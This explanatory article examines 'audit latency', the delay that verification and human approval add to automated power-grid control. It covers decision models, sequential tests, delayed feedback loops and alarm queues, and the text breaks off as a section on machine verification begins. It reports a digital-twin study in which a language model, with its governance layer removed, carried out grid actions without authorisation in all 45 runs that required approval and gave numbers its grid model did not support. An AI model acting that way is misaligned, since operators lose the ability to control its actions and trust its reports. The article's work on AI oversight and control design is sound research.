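# Audit latency in human-supervised automated control

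## What audit latency is, and how fast a power grid can fail

Audit latency is the time that gathering evidence, verifying, justifying, approving and recording add between detecting a need to act and acting. It arises wherever rules require an automated controller or its human supervisor to take these steps before acting. Usually the delay does little harm and the rules catch mistakes. But in a fast event, such as a power failure that spreads from one line to the next, the delay can make the action come too late to work.

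In a hypothetical case, one of two transmission lines into a city fails, and the other picks up its load. The surviving line can carry that much current for five minutes. Within two seconds, a control-room computer calculates that disconnecting one district would bring the flow back to a safe level. Company rules require a second set of measurements (30 seconds), a simulation of the proposed switching (60 seconds), a written reason (40 seconds), an operator's approval (three minutes, because the operator has other alarms to handle) and a log entry (10 seconds). These steps take 5 minutes and 20 seconds. By then the surviving line has tripped (its protective equipment has disconnected it), and the whole city has lost power instead of one district.

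The five minutes are the time budget, which runs from detection to the last moment at which the action still works. The outcome is a missed action, meaning a needed protective action that came too late. If a faulty meter had reported the overload and the line had been in no danger, the same rules would have prevented a false action, in this case a needless blackout of a district. Anyone who argues for removing a check has to count both kinds of error.

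### The parts of the delay

Let B be the time budget, C the time the controller needs to choose an action, A the audit latency and E the time the equipment needs to carry the action out. The action succeeds only if

C + A + E ≤ B.

In the invented case, B is 300 seconds and A is 320, so a faster computer would not have helped. A is the sum of its steps only when each step waits for the one before it. If the simulation can run while someone drafts the reason, A shrinks to the longest chain of steps that depend on each other. If the rules had let the operator write the reason and the log entry after cutting the district's power, A would have fallen to 270 seconds. The cut would have come in time to save the city, and the same documents would have been on file the next morning.

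Gathering is mostly automatic because sensors report to the control room, though an operator may still telephone a substation to confirm a reading. Verifying can mean checking that a number is within range, comparing two meters or simulating the grid after the proposed switching. Software does all of these, and people step in when results conflict. Both programs and people do the justifying. A program can attach its calculation to a proposal almost instantly, while a person who may later have to answer for the decision has to write an explanation. Approval usually falls to a person. Recording could be automatic almost everywhere but often is not. In *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (2022), Marot, Kelly and colleagues, who are engineers from grid operators and research institutes, list logging and reporting among the tasks that operators still do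 by hand, and observe that such work takes mental effort without improving anyone's understanding of the state of the grid.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a prototype that connects a language model to a digital twin of the Greek transmission network, a computer model fed with operational measurements. A separate software layer between the two rejects any tool that is not on a list, checks the format of every request, writes each step to a permanent log and holds any action with side effects until the operator approves it. Each approval is a single-use token tied to one user, session, tool and set of arguments, so approval of one switching plan cannot be used for another. This is good for security, but if conditions shift and the plan changes, the approval process has to start again. The layer itself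 takes 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. That is too short for a person to read and answer a prompt, so the operator's response time adds to the delay.

Audit latency excludes much of what slows people in an emergency. It does not include the time an operator spends unaware of a failed line, confused by a screen, or waiting for a slow computer. A workable test is to imagine the same people with the same training and tools, but without the audit requirement. The delay that disappears is audit latency. This test is hard to apply to real events, such as the blackouts of 1977 in New York and 2025 in Spain and Portugal, because a person who is double-checking and a person who is lost can look the same in a log.

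Evidence also goes stale while more is being gathered. Evidence age is the time since the evidence used for a decision was produced. In the invented case, the first measurements were more than five minutes old when the approval arrived. A long check can end with a well-documented decision based on grid conditions that have since changed.

"Audit latency" is not a standard term. The closest existing term is the "governance latency gap", from a July 2026 policy paper on AI systems that defend infrastructure against hackers (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani). *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* says the gap arises when safe operation "requires action faster than human judgment, authorization or accountability processes" built into existing regulation. Its example is a smart grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while the regulatory procedures take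 minutes or longer. In the notation above, the gap exists when the human and legal part of A is larger than B. Audit latency is broader and easier to measure, because it is a duration, includes the machine's own checks, and exists even when there is plenty of time. The paper has no measurements and relies on a scenario it describes as stylized, so it shows that the gap is possible but not how often a real grid runs into it.

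### Approval, veto and review

In approval mode the machine waits until a person says yes, while in veto mode it acts unless a person stops it in time. If the operator doesn't respond because they are busy, absent or overwhelmed by alarms, the machine does nothing in approval mode and does whatever it proposed in veto mode. Approval mode therefore tends to cause missed actions, and veto mode mistaken ones.

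Veto mode also adds audit latency. If the machine announces its plan and waits 30 seconds for an objection, those 30 seconds count, though a wait for approval has no such fixed limit. A person cannot usefully object to something that will happen in half a second, so at that speed veto mode amounts to letting the machine act alone.

A similar choice comes up when a check cannot finish at all because a server or telephone line is down. A system that fails closed blocks the action, while one that fails open lets it proceed. Failing closed seems obviously right for the door lock on a control room, but much less so for an emergency disconnection that keeps a region's grid from collapsing.

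All of these arrangements concern the pre-action check, which is any step that must finish before an action may go ahead. After-action review examines the action from records once it is over. It adds no delay and cannot prevent harm from the action under review, but it helps people assign blame, make repairs and improve the rules. It also depends on good records. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, recommended that grid companies be required to use data recorders with synchronised clocks.

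Engineers have long avoided the choice between seeking approval just before an action and seeking it afterwards by getting approval well in advance. A pre-authorised action is approved for stated conditions, so nobody needs to approve it when they occur. Most of the grid's fastest defences work this way. Yazdinejad and colleagues want to extend the principle to AI. People would approve the limits of a system's freedom beforehand and examine its logs afterwards, but nobody would authorise individual responses. The weakness is that approval given years ago covers only the conditions somebody thought of at the time.

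### How a grid stays up, and how it comes down

Storing electricity in large quantities is still expensive, so generators have to produce it at the moment customers use it. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 cycles per second in North America, drops when generation falls short of demand and rises when generation exceeds it. Large deviations can damage the turbines.

The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes several defences that act in turn. The spinning mass of the generators resists changes in speed, which gives other controls a little time to act. Governors, which measure the speed of a generator's shaft, then adjust the steam or other force on the turbine within a fraction of a second, before any operator can react. Central software corrects the generators' output more slowly. If the frequency still falls too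 far, relays begin load shedding, which means disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid. Operators can also shed load by hand, for example to relieve an overloaded line, but hesitation or a rule requiring approval can delay them.

Lines also have limits, because current heats the metal, which stretches and sags towards the ground, and a line that sags too close to a tree can short-circuit through the air. How fast this happens depends on the current, the air temperature and the wind. Operators therefore use a normal rating for continuous use and higher ratings for emergencies. A short-time emergency rating is the load that a line may carry for only a few minutes, so it is in effect a published limit on the time the operator has to fix the problem.

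Protective relays on each line measure current and voltage and signal a circuit breaker to open when the readings cross set limits. One common type, the impedance relay, uses the ratio of voltage to current because a short circuit makes it drop sharply. Very heavy load at low voltage can also lower the ratio, so the relay can trip a line that is overloaded but has no short circuit.

People in control rooms manage everything slower. They dispatch the generators, scheduling how much each one produces, and switch equipment in and out of service. These people work for many different organizations. FERC counts about 174 transmission operators and 101 authorities responsible for balancing supply and demand in the United States, with reliability coordinators above them, including 13 in the eastern grid. Operators may need to talk to their neighbors before switching equipment near a border between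 their areas.

Since any piece of equipment can fail without warning, operators must run the grid so that it survives the loss of its most important single component. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion. After a loss, operators must act as soon as practical, and within 30 minutes, to return the grid to its normal limits and to a state in which it could survive the next loss.

An example shows what is at stake in those 30 minutes. Suppose three identical parallel lines each have a normal rating of 400 megawatts and an emergency rating of 440, and each carries 290, for a total of 870. If one line trips, its power shifts to the other two at once, because electricity divides among all the available paths. Each remaining line now carries 435 megawatts, which is above its normal rating but just within its emergency rating, so the system has met the N-1 criterion. If a second line trips before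 the operators react, the third receives all 870 megawatts, almost twice its emergency rating, and trips too. To protect against that second loss, the operators have to cut the total flow by 430 megawatts, to 440, by moving generation elsewhere or shedding load.

On a real network, the power from the third line shifts to lines further away and overloads them, and the failures spread outwards in a cascade. In 2003, according to a course text from PDHonline, the failure of lines around Cleveland and Akron pushed power onto lines to the west and east, and the sudden load caused impedance relays to trip a series of lines in northern Ohio. The failures moved west across Ohio and then north into Michigan. Each relay protected its own line but shifted more load onto the next. No human check slowed these trips, and the failures still spread, so acting faster is not always a remedy.

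New kinds of very large customer, such as data centres, are shortening some of the time budgets. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, published a voluntary guideline on these customers in May 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that NERC has seen their demand drop, or swing rapidly up and down, within seconds, leaving operators little or no room to respond. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, from the regional reliability body in Texas, contains the same warning. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in an announcement that AZoM carried in 2026, says a data centre's demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds.

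### Timescales

The table compares these processes. One cycle is a sixtieth of a second, or about 17 milliseconds. Entries marked as rules of thumb are round figures that power engineers commonly use; actual values vary by company and device.

| Process | Usual time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software enforcing the rules on an AI agent's request | 12 to 16 milliseconds | Mylonas and colleagues |
| Sharp change in a data centre's demand | Tens of milliseconds | AZoM |
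| Relay and breaker disconnecting a short-circuited line | 3 to 6 cycles (50 to 100 milliseconds) | Rule of thumb |
| Loss of stability | A few cycles at the fastest; otherwise seconds or minutes | U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force |
| Governors adjusting generators | A fraction of a second | FERC |
| Automatic load shedding, once frequency crosses the threshold | A few tenths of a second | Rule of thumb |
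| Control-room data scan | Every 2 to 10 seconds | Rule of thumb |
| Dispatch of generators in US power markets | Every 5 minutes | Rule of thumb |
| Short-time emergency rating of a line | Often 5 to 15 minutes | Rule of thumb |
| Starting a gas turbine; starting a steam plant | Minutes; up to several hours | FERC |
| Operators returning the grid to normal limits after a loss | 30 minutes at most | FERC |
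| People escalating a cyber incident through procedures | Minutes to hours | Yazdinejad and colleagues |

Grid events that last only cycles or tenths of a second are too fast for human approval, so relays and automatic load shedding handle them under approval given in advance. Approval can make the difference between success and failure in the middle of the range, from several seconds to half an hour, such as when a line is overloaded but has not yet tripped, or when a grid has lost one component and could not survive losing another. A person then has time to act, but perhaps not to complete every check as well. The control room's data scan also sets a minimum delay, since a controller that relies on it may start with evidence that is already several seconds old.

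### What AI does in control rooms in late 2026

In late 2026, AI in grid control rooms forecasts, sorts information and gives advice, and operators do the switching. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as a source of better forecasts and of recommendations to operators. The California Independent System Operator has gone further, using agents (programs built on language models that carry out several steps on their own) to review requests to take equipment out of service. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account by the company that supplies the system, reports that it analyses more than 500 such requests in under eight minutes each night, before human reviewers start work. Those reviewers keep the final authority, which fits the plan set out for the California operator during the pilot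 in Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, where the AI's suggestions stay advisory. The national laboratories also leave decisions to people. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* presents its agents as a co-pilot, tested on standard grid models, and the Pacific Northwest laboratory is testing tools that prepare information for a human decision. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026) shows an alarm-analysis tool from the National Laboratory of the Rockies and lists reasons for the industry's caution, including extreme cases absent from an AI's training and confidentiality agreements that keep grid data out of that training. Yazdinejad and colleagues report that current practice typically confines automated cyber defence to the computer network and bars it from changing relay logic or operating physical switches without human authorisation.

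The restriction applies to AI, not to automation in general. Marot and colleagues describe control rooms in which software already adjusts generators, recloses lines after a brief fault and triggers special protection schemes without human approval. Those devices follow fixed rules that engineers can examine in advance. A language model's next proposal is harder to predict, so a person must again approve each action just before it is taken.

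Meanwhile, researchers are building agents that could do more. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to propose which lines to open when a utility cuts power to prevent wildfires, in a format that makes the plans easy to verify before anyone uses them. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, presents an agent that repairs faults in a simulated grid by trial and error. In one run, it takes a line out of service, finds the voltage too high at two points, turns down the generators, recalculates and confirms that no violation remains. It can repeat this loop up to 50 times. A wrong attempt does no harm in a simulator, but on a live grid every attempt would either be a real action or have to be simulated first. If attempts were simulated first, the time the loop takes would add to the audit latency.

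When Mylonas and colleagues removed their layer of checks, the same language model carried out the action without authorisation in all 45 runs that called for approval, and the grid model's results supported the numbers in only 39.2% of the language model's answers. With the layer in place, its rules held in all 1,416 runs across four language models. The test ran on a digital twin, so no customer could have lost power, but the results still give operators a good reason to want a check. The software's share of that check takes only 12 to 16 milliseconds.

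## Theory: when waiting for evidence costs more than acting wrongly

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a software check on a simulated robot's commands took less than a millionth of a second, so skipping such a check would save almost no time. An operator's approval can take minutes, and whether to wait for it depends on how likely the emergency is to be real, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and how quickly the chance to act disappears.

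### Act now or check first

Suppose an alarm signals an overload that only load shedding can relieve. Let p be the probability that the overload is real, F the loss from shedding load on a false alarm, and M the loss from failing to shed load when the overload is real. If acting at once always relieves a real overload, the expected loss from doing so is (1 − p)F, because the loss occurs only when the alarm is false.

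The alternative is to run a check that takes time t. Its sensitivity s is the probability that it confirms a real emergency, and its false-alarm rate f is the probability that it confirms one that isn't real. Meanwhile the chance to act may disappear. If it disappears at a constant rate r, the window for action lasts 1/r on average, and the probability that it is still open after time t is exp(−rt). Checking first then has an average cost of

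pM(1 − s·exp(−rt)) + (1 − p)fF.

The first part comes from real emergencies that the check confirms too late or not at all, and the second from false alarms that it confirms.

With p = 0.1, F = 1, M = 20, s = 0.99, f = 0.05 and a window that lasts ten minutes on average, acting immediately has an expected loss of 0.9. An instantaneous check would reduce this to 0.065, and a one-minute check to 0.25. The break-even point is a check of about 5.5 minutes, and a ten-minute check raises the expected loss to 1.32. If the window lasts ten seconds on average, the break-even point falls to about 5.5 seconds. An operator would barely have read the alarm by then, so it is better to cut the power at once, even though nine alarms in ten are false.

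Setting the two costs equal gives the longest check worth running:

t* = (1/r) · ln[ pMs / (pM − (1 − p)(1 − f)F) ].

This formula applies when acting without evidence is better than doing nothing, which has an expected loss of pM (2 in the example). When emergencies are rare or minor enough that pM is less than (1 − p)F, the sensible default is to leave the power on, and the check must do better than that default. The limit is then (1/r) · ln[ pMs / ((1 − p)fF) ].

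The table uses whichever formula fits, with the same s and f. Its entries are in minutes if the average window is ten minutes, and in seconds if it is ten seconds.

| Probability that the emergency is real | M is 5 times F | M is 20 times F | M is 100 times F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.0 | 20.9 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 24.0 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.4 | Never pays |
| 90% | 0.1 | Never pays | Never pays |

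The limit is longest when acting without a check and doing nothing have about the same expected loss, because new evidence is most useful then. At p = 0.1, this happens when M is nine times F, and the limit is about 30 minutes. "Never pays" means that even an instantaneous check would be worse than acting. Let R be the expected loss from doing nothing divided by the expected loss from acting, or pM / ((1 − p)F). If R is above (1 − f)/(1 − s), which is 95 here, the operator should act even after a negative result. If R is below f/s, about 0.05, the operator should hold back even after a positive one. In both cases, the check only adds delay because it cannot change the decision.

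These limits are sensitive to errors in the estimates behind them. With M at 20 times F, an operator who puts p at 50% when it is 10% will stop checking after 23 seconds instead of five and a half minutes. The constant rate r is also a simplification. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz and several collaborators studied such decisions between 1987 and 1997, in papers that went online in 2013. In *Time-Critical Action*, Horvitz and Seiver (2013) distinguish urgency, where every second of delay does some harm, from a deadline, where delay does almost no harm until a certain moment and a great deal afterwards. They also consider the common case where nobody knows exactly when the deadline is.

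If the grid operator in the example knew the window would last exactly ten minutes, a nine-minute check would add a loss of only 0.065, compared with 1.24 when the window only averages ten minutes. This is why a published short-time emergency rating is so valuable. Horvitz and Seiver also point out that people may not know when the trouble began. If a line with a five-minute rating was overloaded for two minutes before anyone noticed, the operator has three minutes left.

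### How much evidence to demand

So far the check has had a fixed length and fixed error rates, but a controller that receives a stream of measurements can choose when to stop checking. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test. After each reading, the controller divides the probability of that reading in a real emergency by its probability in normal conditions, then adds the logarithm of the result to a running total. It declares an emergency if the total rises above an upper threshold, dismisses the alarm if the total falls below a lower threshold, and otherwise takes another reading.

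Srivastava, Plarre and Bullo (2009), in *Randomized Sensor Selection in Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, give the thresholds. In the notation above they are

upper: ln(s/f), lower: ln((1 − s)/(1 − f)).

For s = 0.99 and f = 0.05, these come to 2.99 and −4.55. The number of readings needed depends on D, the average amount that each one adds to the total in a real emergency. Suppose that the overloaded and normal flows differ by one standard deviation of the meter's random error, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. D is then 0.5. If the emergency is real, the test needs on average

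[s · ln(s/f) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − f))] / D = 5.8 readings.

Dismissing a false alarm takes longer, 8.4 readings on average, because the lower threshold is further from zero. Multiplying the number of readings by the interval between scans gives the time in seconds. The next table lists these times for a real emergency, with s fixed at 0.99 and increasingly strict values of f.

| False-alarm rate allowed | Readings | Scan every 2 seconds | Scan every 4 seconds | Scan every 10 seconds |
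|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8 | 12 s | 23 s | 58 s |
| 0.5% | 10.4 | 21 s | 42 s | 104 s |
| 0.05% | 14.9 | 30 s | 60 s | 149 s |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms takes about 4.6 more readings, or 18 seconds at a four-second scan. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on the average window. Using the earlier loss values and an average window of ten minutes, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% raises the total loss from about 0.14 to 0.16, because the extra delay adds more loss than the greater accuracy removes. With an average window of an hour, the same change lowers the total loss from 0.08 to 0.05. With an average window of ten seconds, even the loosest test on the fastest scan takes twice the 5.5 seconds available.

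No other way of using the same readings would help much. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer readings on average, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) recounts. By the formulas in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026), a fixed-length test with a 1% chance of each error takes 2.4 times as long as a sequential test does on average. In practice the total usually jumps past a threshold, so the real test runs a reading or so longer than the formula gives, and Wald's thresholds do not guarantee both error rates exactly.

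The test can also take longer than its average. If the flow is exactly halfway between the normal and overloaded levels, the test takes about 14 readings on average, nearly a minute at a four-second scan, and some runs can take much longer. A controller with a deadline therefore needs a rule for what to do if time runs out before the test reaches a decision.

Consulting more sensors doesn't necessarily speed up a decision. Srivastava and colleagues consider a supervisor who can look at only one sensor at a time and wants to decide as quickly as possible. If a given conclusion is true, the supervisor reaches it fastest by using only the sensor that supplies the most information per second. To decide quickly on average across two possible conclusions, the supervisor needs no more than two sensors. For example, if a call to a substation takes 90 seconds and provides as much information as four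 meter readings, which together take 16 seconds, the readings are the better choice. A rule that demands three separate confirmations would only slow this supervisor down, provided that the sensors' errors are independent.

Wald's test is designed to meet fixed error targets as quickly as possible. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013) lets the targets depend on urgency. It multiplies the value of an answer, which grows as the computer refines it, by a factor that shrinks with time. The product rises, peaks and then falls, so the computer should stop at the peak even though more work would still improve the answer. When the value decays faster, a cruder method that improves quickly at first overtakes a more precise one. In an extreme emergency, a stored rule that needs hardly any computation can beat both, which is the theoretical argument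 for pre-authorised actions.

*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) tests the idea with Protos, a program that determines how long to compute before recommending treatment in a medical emergency. In one case, a patient has very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause is either heart failure, for which doctors remove fluid from the body, or a loss of blood volume, for which they add it. The wrong treatment can kill the patient. Protos computed for 115 seconds, until the evidence was conclusive, and recommended treating for heart failure. In a second version of the case, the patient's blood pressure was lower, which made the value of that treatment decay eight times as fast. Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before the evidence was conclusive, because it estimated that further delay would do more harm than further computation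 would do good.

Horvitz and Rutledge also show that the probability needed to justify an action rises as the action loses value. In the load-shedding example, acting after a delay t is justified only if p exceeds F / (F + M·exp(−rt)). With an average window of ten minutes, this threshold is 4.8% at the start, 12% after ten minutes and 27% after twenty. A 10% probability can therefore justify acting at the start but not ten minutes later.

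Protos decided whether to continue deliberating one step at a time. In some cases it kept rating the next step as worthwhile while the overall value of its decision fell. Sometimes greater urgency made it deliberate longer, because the probability and the rising threshold stayed close together. People who add one more quick check at a time can make the same mistake, which is a reason to set a total time limit in advance.

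### Delay inside a control loop

Load shedding may be a single act, but much of grid control consists of repeated small corrections, each based on the latest measurement. Delay causes a different problem for these corrections, because a late one can itself do harm.

Let x be the deviation from a target, such as the difference between the actual and scheduled flow to a neighboring grid. A controller pushes x back towards zero at a speed proportional to the deviation it measured T seconds earlier:

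x′(t) = −k·x(t − T).

The gain k is the strength of the response. With k = 0.1 per second, the controller removes a tenth of the measured deviation each second. How the deviation x changes over time depends on kT, the product of the gain and the delay. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives three ranges for this product. Up to 1/e (about 0.37), x returns smoothly to zero. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), x overshoots and oscillates, but the oscillations die out. Above π/2, they grow. With k = 0.1 per second, the return is smooth for delays up to 3.7 seconds, and the loop becomes unstable beyond 15.7 seconds.

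At the stability limit, a full swing takes four times as long as the delay, according to *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022). A correct response can therefore make things worse, because it arrives a quarter of a swing late. By then x has returned from its peak to zero and needs no correction, but the controller is responding to the peak and pushes x past zero at full strength. If the delay is any longer, the controller spends more of each swing pushing x away from zero than pushing it back, so each swing is larger than the last.

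Suppose that an operator had to approve every correction and took three minutes each time, as in the hypothetical overloaded-line case. The controller would be stable only if k were below 0.0087, which means it could correct less than 1% of the deviation per second. Avoiding overshoot would require k to be about four times smaller. Such weak corrections may be fine for a slow drift in demand, but they are useless against a sudden loss of generation.

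The limit is stricter when the deviation grows by itself. If it grows at rate a, the equation becomes

x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T),

and k must exceed a for the controller to have any chance. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, show that such a controller fails at every gain once aT reaches 1. For a given gain, the longest tolerable delay is

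arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²).

If a = 0.1 per second, an uncorrected deviation doubles about every seven seconds, and no gain k can cope with a delay of ten seconds. The longest delay the system can tolerate is 9.4 seconds with k = 0.11, 6.0 seconds with k = 0.2, and 2.8 seconds with k = 0.5. Reacting harder to make up for a late response therefore leaves less room for delay.

Grid models show the same problem. Böttcher, Otto and colleagues (2019), in *Time delay effects in the control of synchronous electricity grids*, modelled the automatic control that restores the frequency of the continental European grid after a disturbance, including the delay in measuring the error, communicating it and starting the response. They divided the grid into two areas and added extra load for 1.5 seconds. The grid recovered with no delay, but the disturbance grew with a delay of two seconds. With a delay of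 4.5 seconds the grid recovered again, because the longer delay happened to bring the corrections back into step with the oscillation. *Modeling the dynamics and control of power systems* (2020) describes the opposite case, in which a delay of half the grid's natural period of oscillation makes the control amplify disturbances instead of damping them.

In a loop with a constant delay, a longer delay is not always worse. But if an approval takes 20 seconds one time and three minutes the next, the delay cannot be relied on to stay at a favorable value. Böttcher and colleagues also find that when the control responds to accumulated past error, stable operation is impossible beyond a certain delay, and that this limit gets shorter as the response gets stronger.

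Some control loops leave no time for human approval. *Distributed Cooperative Control of BESSs in AC and DC Hybrid Microgrid* (2026) lists the longest communication delays that several grid functions can tolerate: 15 milliseconds for automation on local distribution networks, 100 for automation inside substations and 200 for wide-area monitoring. The tolerable delay also depends on the controller's design. In simulations for *Primary frequency regulation with load-side participation* (2016), a 50-millisecond delay destabilized one scheme for adjusting customers' demand but not another.

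Prediction can compensate for some of the delay. Kunisch and Rodrigues have the controller estimate what the state will be when its action takes effect, and respond to that estimate instead of the old measurement. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, in a study of robot control, that extrapolation completely removes the error from the delay if the state drifts at a known, constant rate. Extrapolation cannot account for unexpected events during the delay, so the age of the evidence matters most when events are least predictable, as in a cascade, where the next line could trip before the action takes effect.

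### When alarms queue

The calculations so far involve one alarm. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to check an alarm, and alarms normally arrive at random, about one every five minutes. The average wait before a check begins is then less than two seconds, so the rule seems harmless.

Now a cascade produces 20 alarms, one every two seconds. The operator checks them in order, and each check still takes 30 seconds. The nth alarm arrives 2(n − 1) seconds after the first, and its check finishes 30n seconds after the first arrived, so its delay is 28n + 2 seconds. The delay is 282 seconds for the tenth alarm and 562 seconds for the twentieth. If each problem has a time budget of five minutes, the last ten results come too late.

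If the check took 15 seconds, the twentieth alarm would wait 262 seconds and all 20 results would arrive in time. A second operator would help about as much, with a longest delay of 264 seconds. If the pressure slowed a single operator to 45 seconds per alarm, only the first six results would meet the deadline. Queue models of human supervisors allow for this effect. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) surveys models in which the time a task takes depends on how busy the operator has been. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) models an operator who chooses how carefully to handle each task. More care takes more time, and skipping some tasks keeps the queue from growing without limit.

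The order of the queue also matters. If the alarm that decides the region's fate arrives fifteenth, it waits about seven minutes in a first-come, first-served queue, but no more than a minute if it is moved to the front. Horvitz and Seiver describe a suitable measure for sorting, the expected cost of delayed action, which is the value of the best action taken now minus the value of the best action taken after the delay. They applied it to deciding which injured people paramedics should send to hospital first. The measure was originally used to prioritize the information on screen in Vista, a system that helped NASA engineers monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, report that Vista ranked possible faults by the cost of waiting to review them. They also count the time it takes to read a piece of information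 as part of its cost, so showing an operator more can lead to a worse decision.

Software also queues, but less severely. In a simulated wildfire-monitoring system in *Governance-Constrained Agentic AI* (2026), confirming permanent records took 35% longer during a fivefold burst of alerts. Human performance may decline more abruptly. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) summarizes psychological research in which overloading working memory makes thinking collapse rather than slow down. According to the same review, 85% to 99.4% of hospital alarms are invalid, and staff learn to respond slowly to all of them.

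Overloaded reviewers may also start approving everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each decision the strongest and slowest form of human control, and warns that high volume turns it into rubber-stamping. In the act-or-check formula, a rubber stamp has s = 1 and f = 1, so it stops no false actions but still takes time. With the original costs and an average window of ten minutes, a three-minute rubber stamp raises the expected cost to 1.42, compared with 0.9 for acting without a check.

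### The strongest case for checking

The numbers above favor speed partly because of four assumptions: a false action does one-twentieth as much harm as a missed one, the errors in successive readings are independent, nobody is tampering with the readings, and the person deciding cares about the same harms as everyone else. Relaxing these assumptions strengthens the case for checking, though each of the resulting arguments has limits.

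Some actions cannot be undone. An operator can reconnect a district within the hour, but if switching wrecks a large transformer, repairs may take months. If F rises from 1 to 5 in the original example, acting without checking becomes worse than doing nothing, and the longest worthwhile check grows from 5.5 minutes to almost 22. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which proposes a design for software built around AI agents, accordingly reserves human review for cases such as high-stakes or irreversible actions and lets routine work proceed.

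But this argument favors waiting only if waiting is reversible. Horvitz and Barry describe a Shuttle engine that develops a fault during a critical burn. Continuing the burn could destroy the spacecraft, while stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. The engine keeps firing while the engineers deliberate, so delaying means choosing to continue. A power grid that is losing lines is in a similar position.

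Sensors can also be wrong together. Suppose each of two meters falsely shows an overload 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at once only 0.25% of the time. If a fault in shared equipment also makes both read high 1% of the time, the figure rises to about 1.25%, and adding more meters to that equipment cannot bring it below 1%. The controller could not reach the 0.05% target in the table of Wald tests, however long it waited. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that the two-threshold test is generally no longer optimal when readings are not independent. Its actual error rate can also be far above its target. In the example, a meter stuck at the overload level would push the test past its overload threshold after six readings, or 24 seconds.

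A different kind of evidence, such as a call to someone who can see the equipment, protects against this, but more readings of the same kind do not. The evidence doesn't always have to come from a person. Vista's models included the ways sensors fail, so the system could treat a reading that moved in a physically impossible direction as a sign of a broken sensor. This kind of check takes a computer very little time, but engineers have to anticipate the failure.

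Deliberate deception is harder to handle because an attacker chooses the errors. Anyone who can forge the measurements that trigger load shedding can use the controller to black out a district, and the faster the controller acts, the less time anyone has to notice. The false-alarm rate in normal operation does not measure this risk. The best defense is to check the measurements through a channel that the attacker does not control, even if the check is slow.

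A mandatory check protects against forged emergencies, but it also gives attackers a way to obstruct the response to real ones. *RADAMS* (2021) models attacks that overload operators with alerts so that they miss the one that matters. If the system fails closed, an attacker can also stop the emergency response by blocking the approval channel.

The last argument is that people who must justify an action may take more care before proposing it, so the requirement could prevent bad actions that no reviewer ever sees. Suppose that the chance of an emergency is 2%, with M = 20 and F = 1. Society's expected loss is 0.98 from shedding load and 0.4 from doing nothing, so the operator should wait. But an operator who bears only a quarter of the loss from a needless blackout, and all of the loss from a missed emergency, expects to lose 0.245 by acting and 0.4 by waiting, and will cut the power. Having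 to explain the decision could raise the operator's expected loss from acting above 0.4, which would prevent the blackout.

The prospect of blame can also deter operators from taking action that is needed. At a 10% chance of an emergency, the expected harm to society is 0.9 if the operator acts and 2 if the operator does nothing. If blame makes a needless blackout feel three times as bad to the operator, the expected harm of acting rises to 2.7 in the operator's view, and the operator waits. This is likely when the rules require operators to justify acting but not waiting.

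Operators usually have much the same reason to be careful whether they must explain an action before or after taking it, as long as the review is competent and has consequences. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which discusses the supervision of advanced AI development, observes that a review's length does not determine its quality. It also argues that accountability matters only while there is still time to change what happens next. For an irreversible action, that time ends when the action begins.

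## Tests on machines: what verification, signatures and logs cost in time

Engineers have timed many of the checks that machines make without human help, with results from a few millionths of a second to about half a second. An operator with five minutes to act would not notice such delays. They matter when a relay must receive its command within three thousandths of a second, or when the evidence was already old before the check began.

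### A vehicle that asks for a green light

An ambulance approaching an intersection can request priority from the traffic signal, which has to check whether the request is trustworthy before the ambulance arrives. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, tested this check with a simulated vehicle and real security hardware. A small on-board computer sends its hardware address and a digital fingerprint of its software, and a roadside computer compares them with a list of approved units. The roadside computer must also prove that nobody has tampered with its own files, because a compromised computer could grant any request. A security chip and a monitoring program produce this proof every two seconds, so the latest proof may be up to two seconds old when a request comes in.

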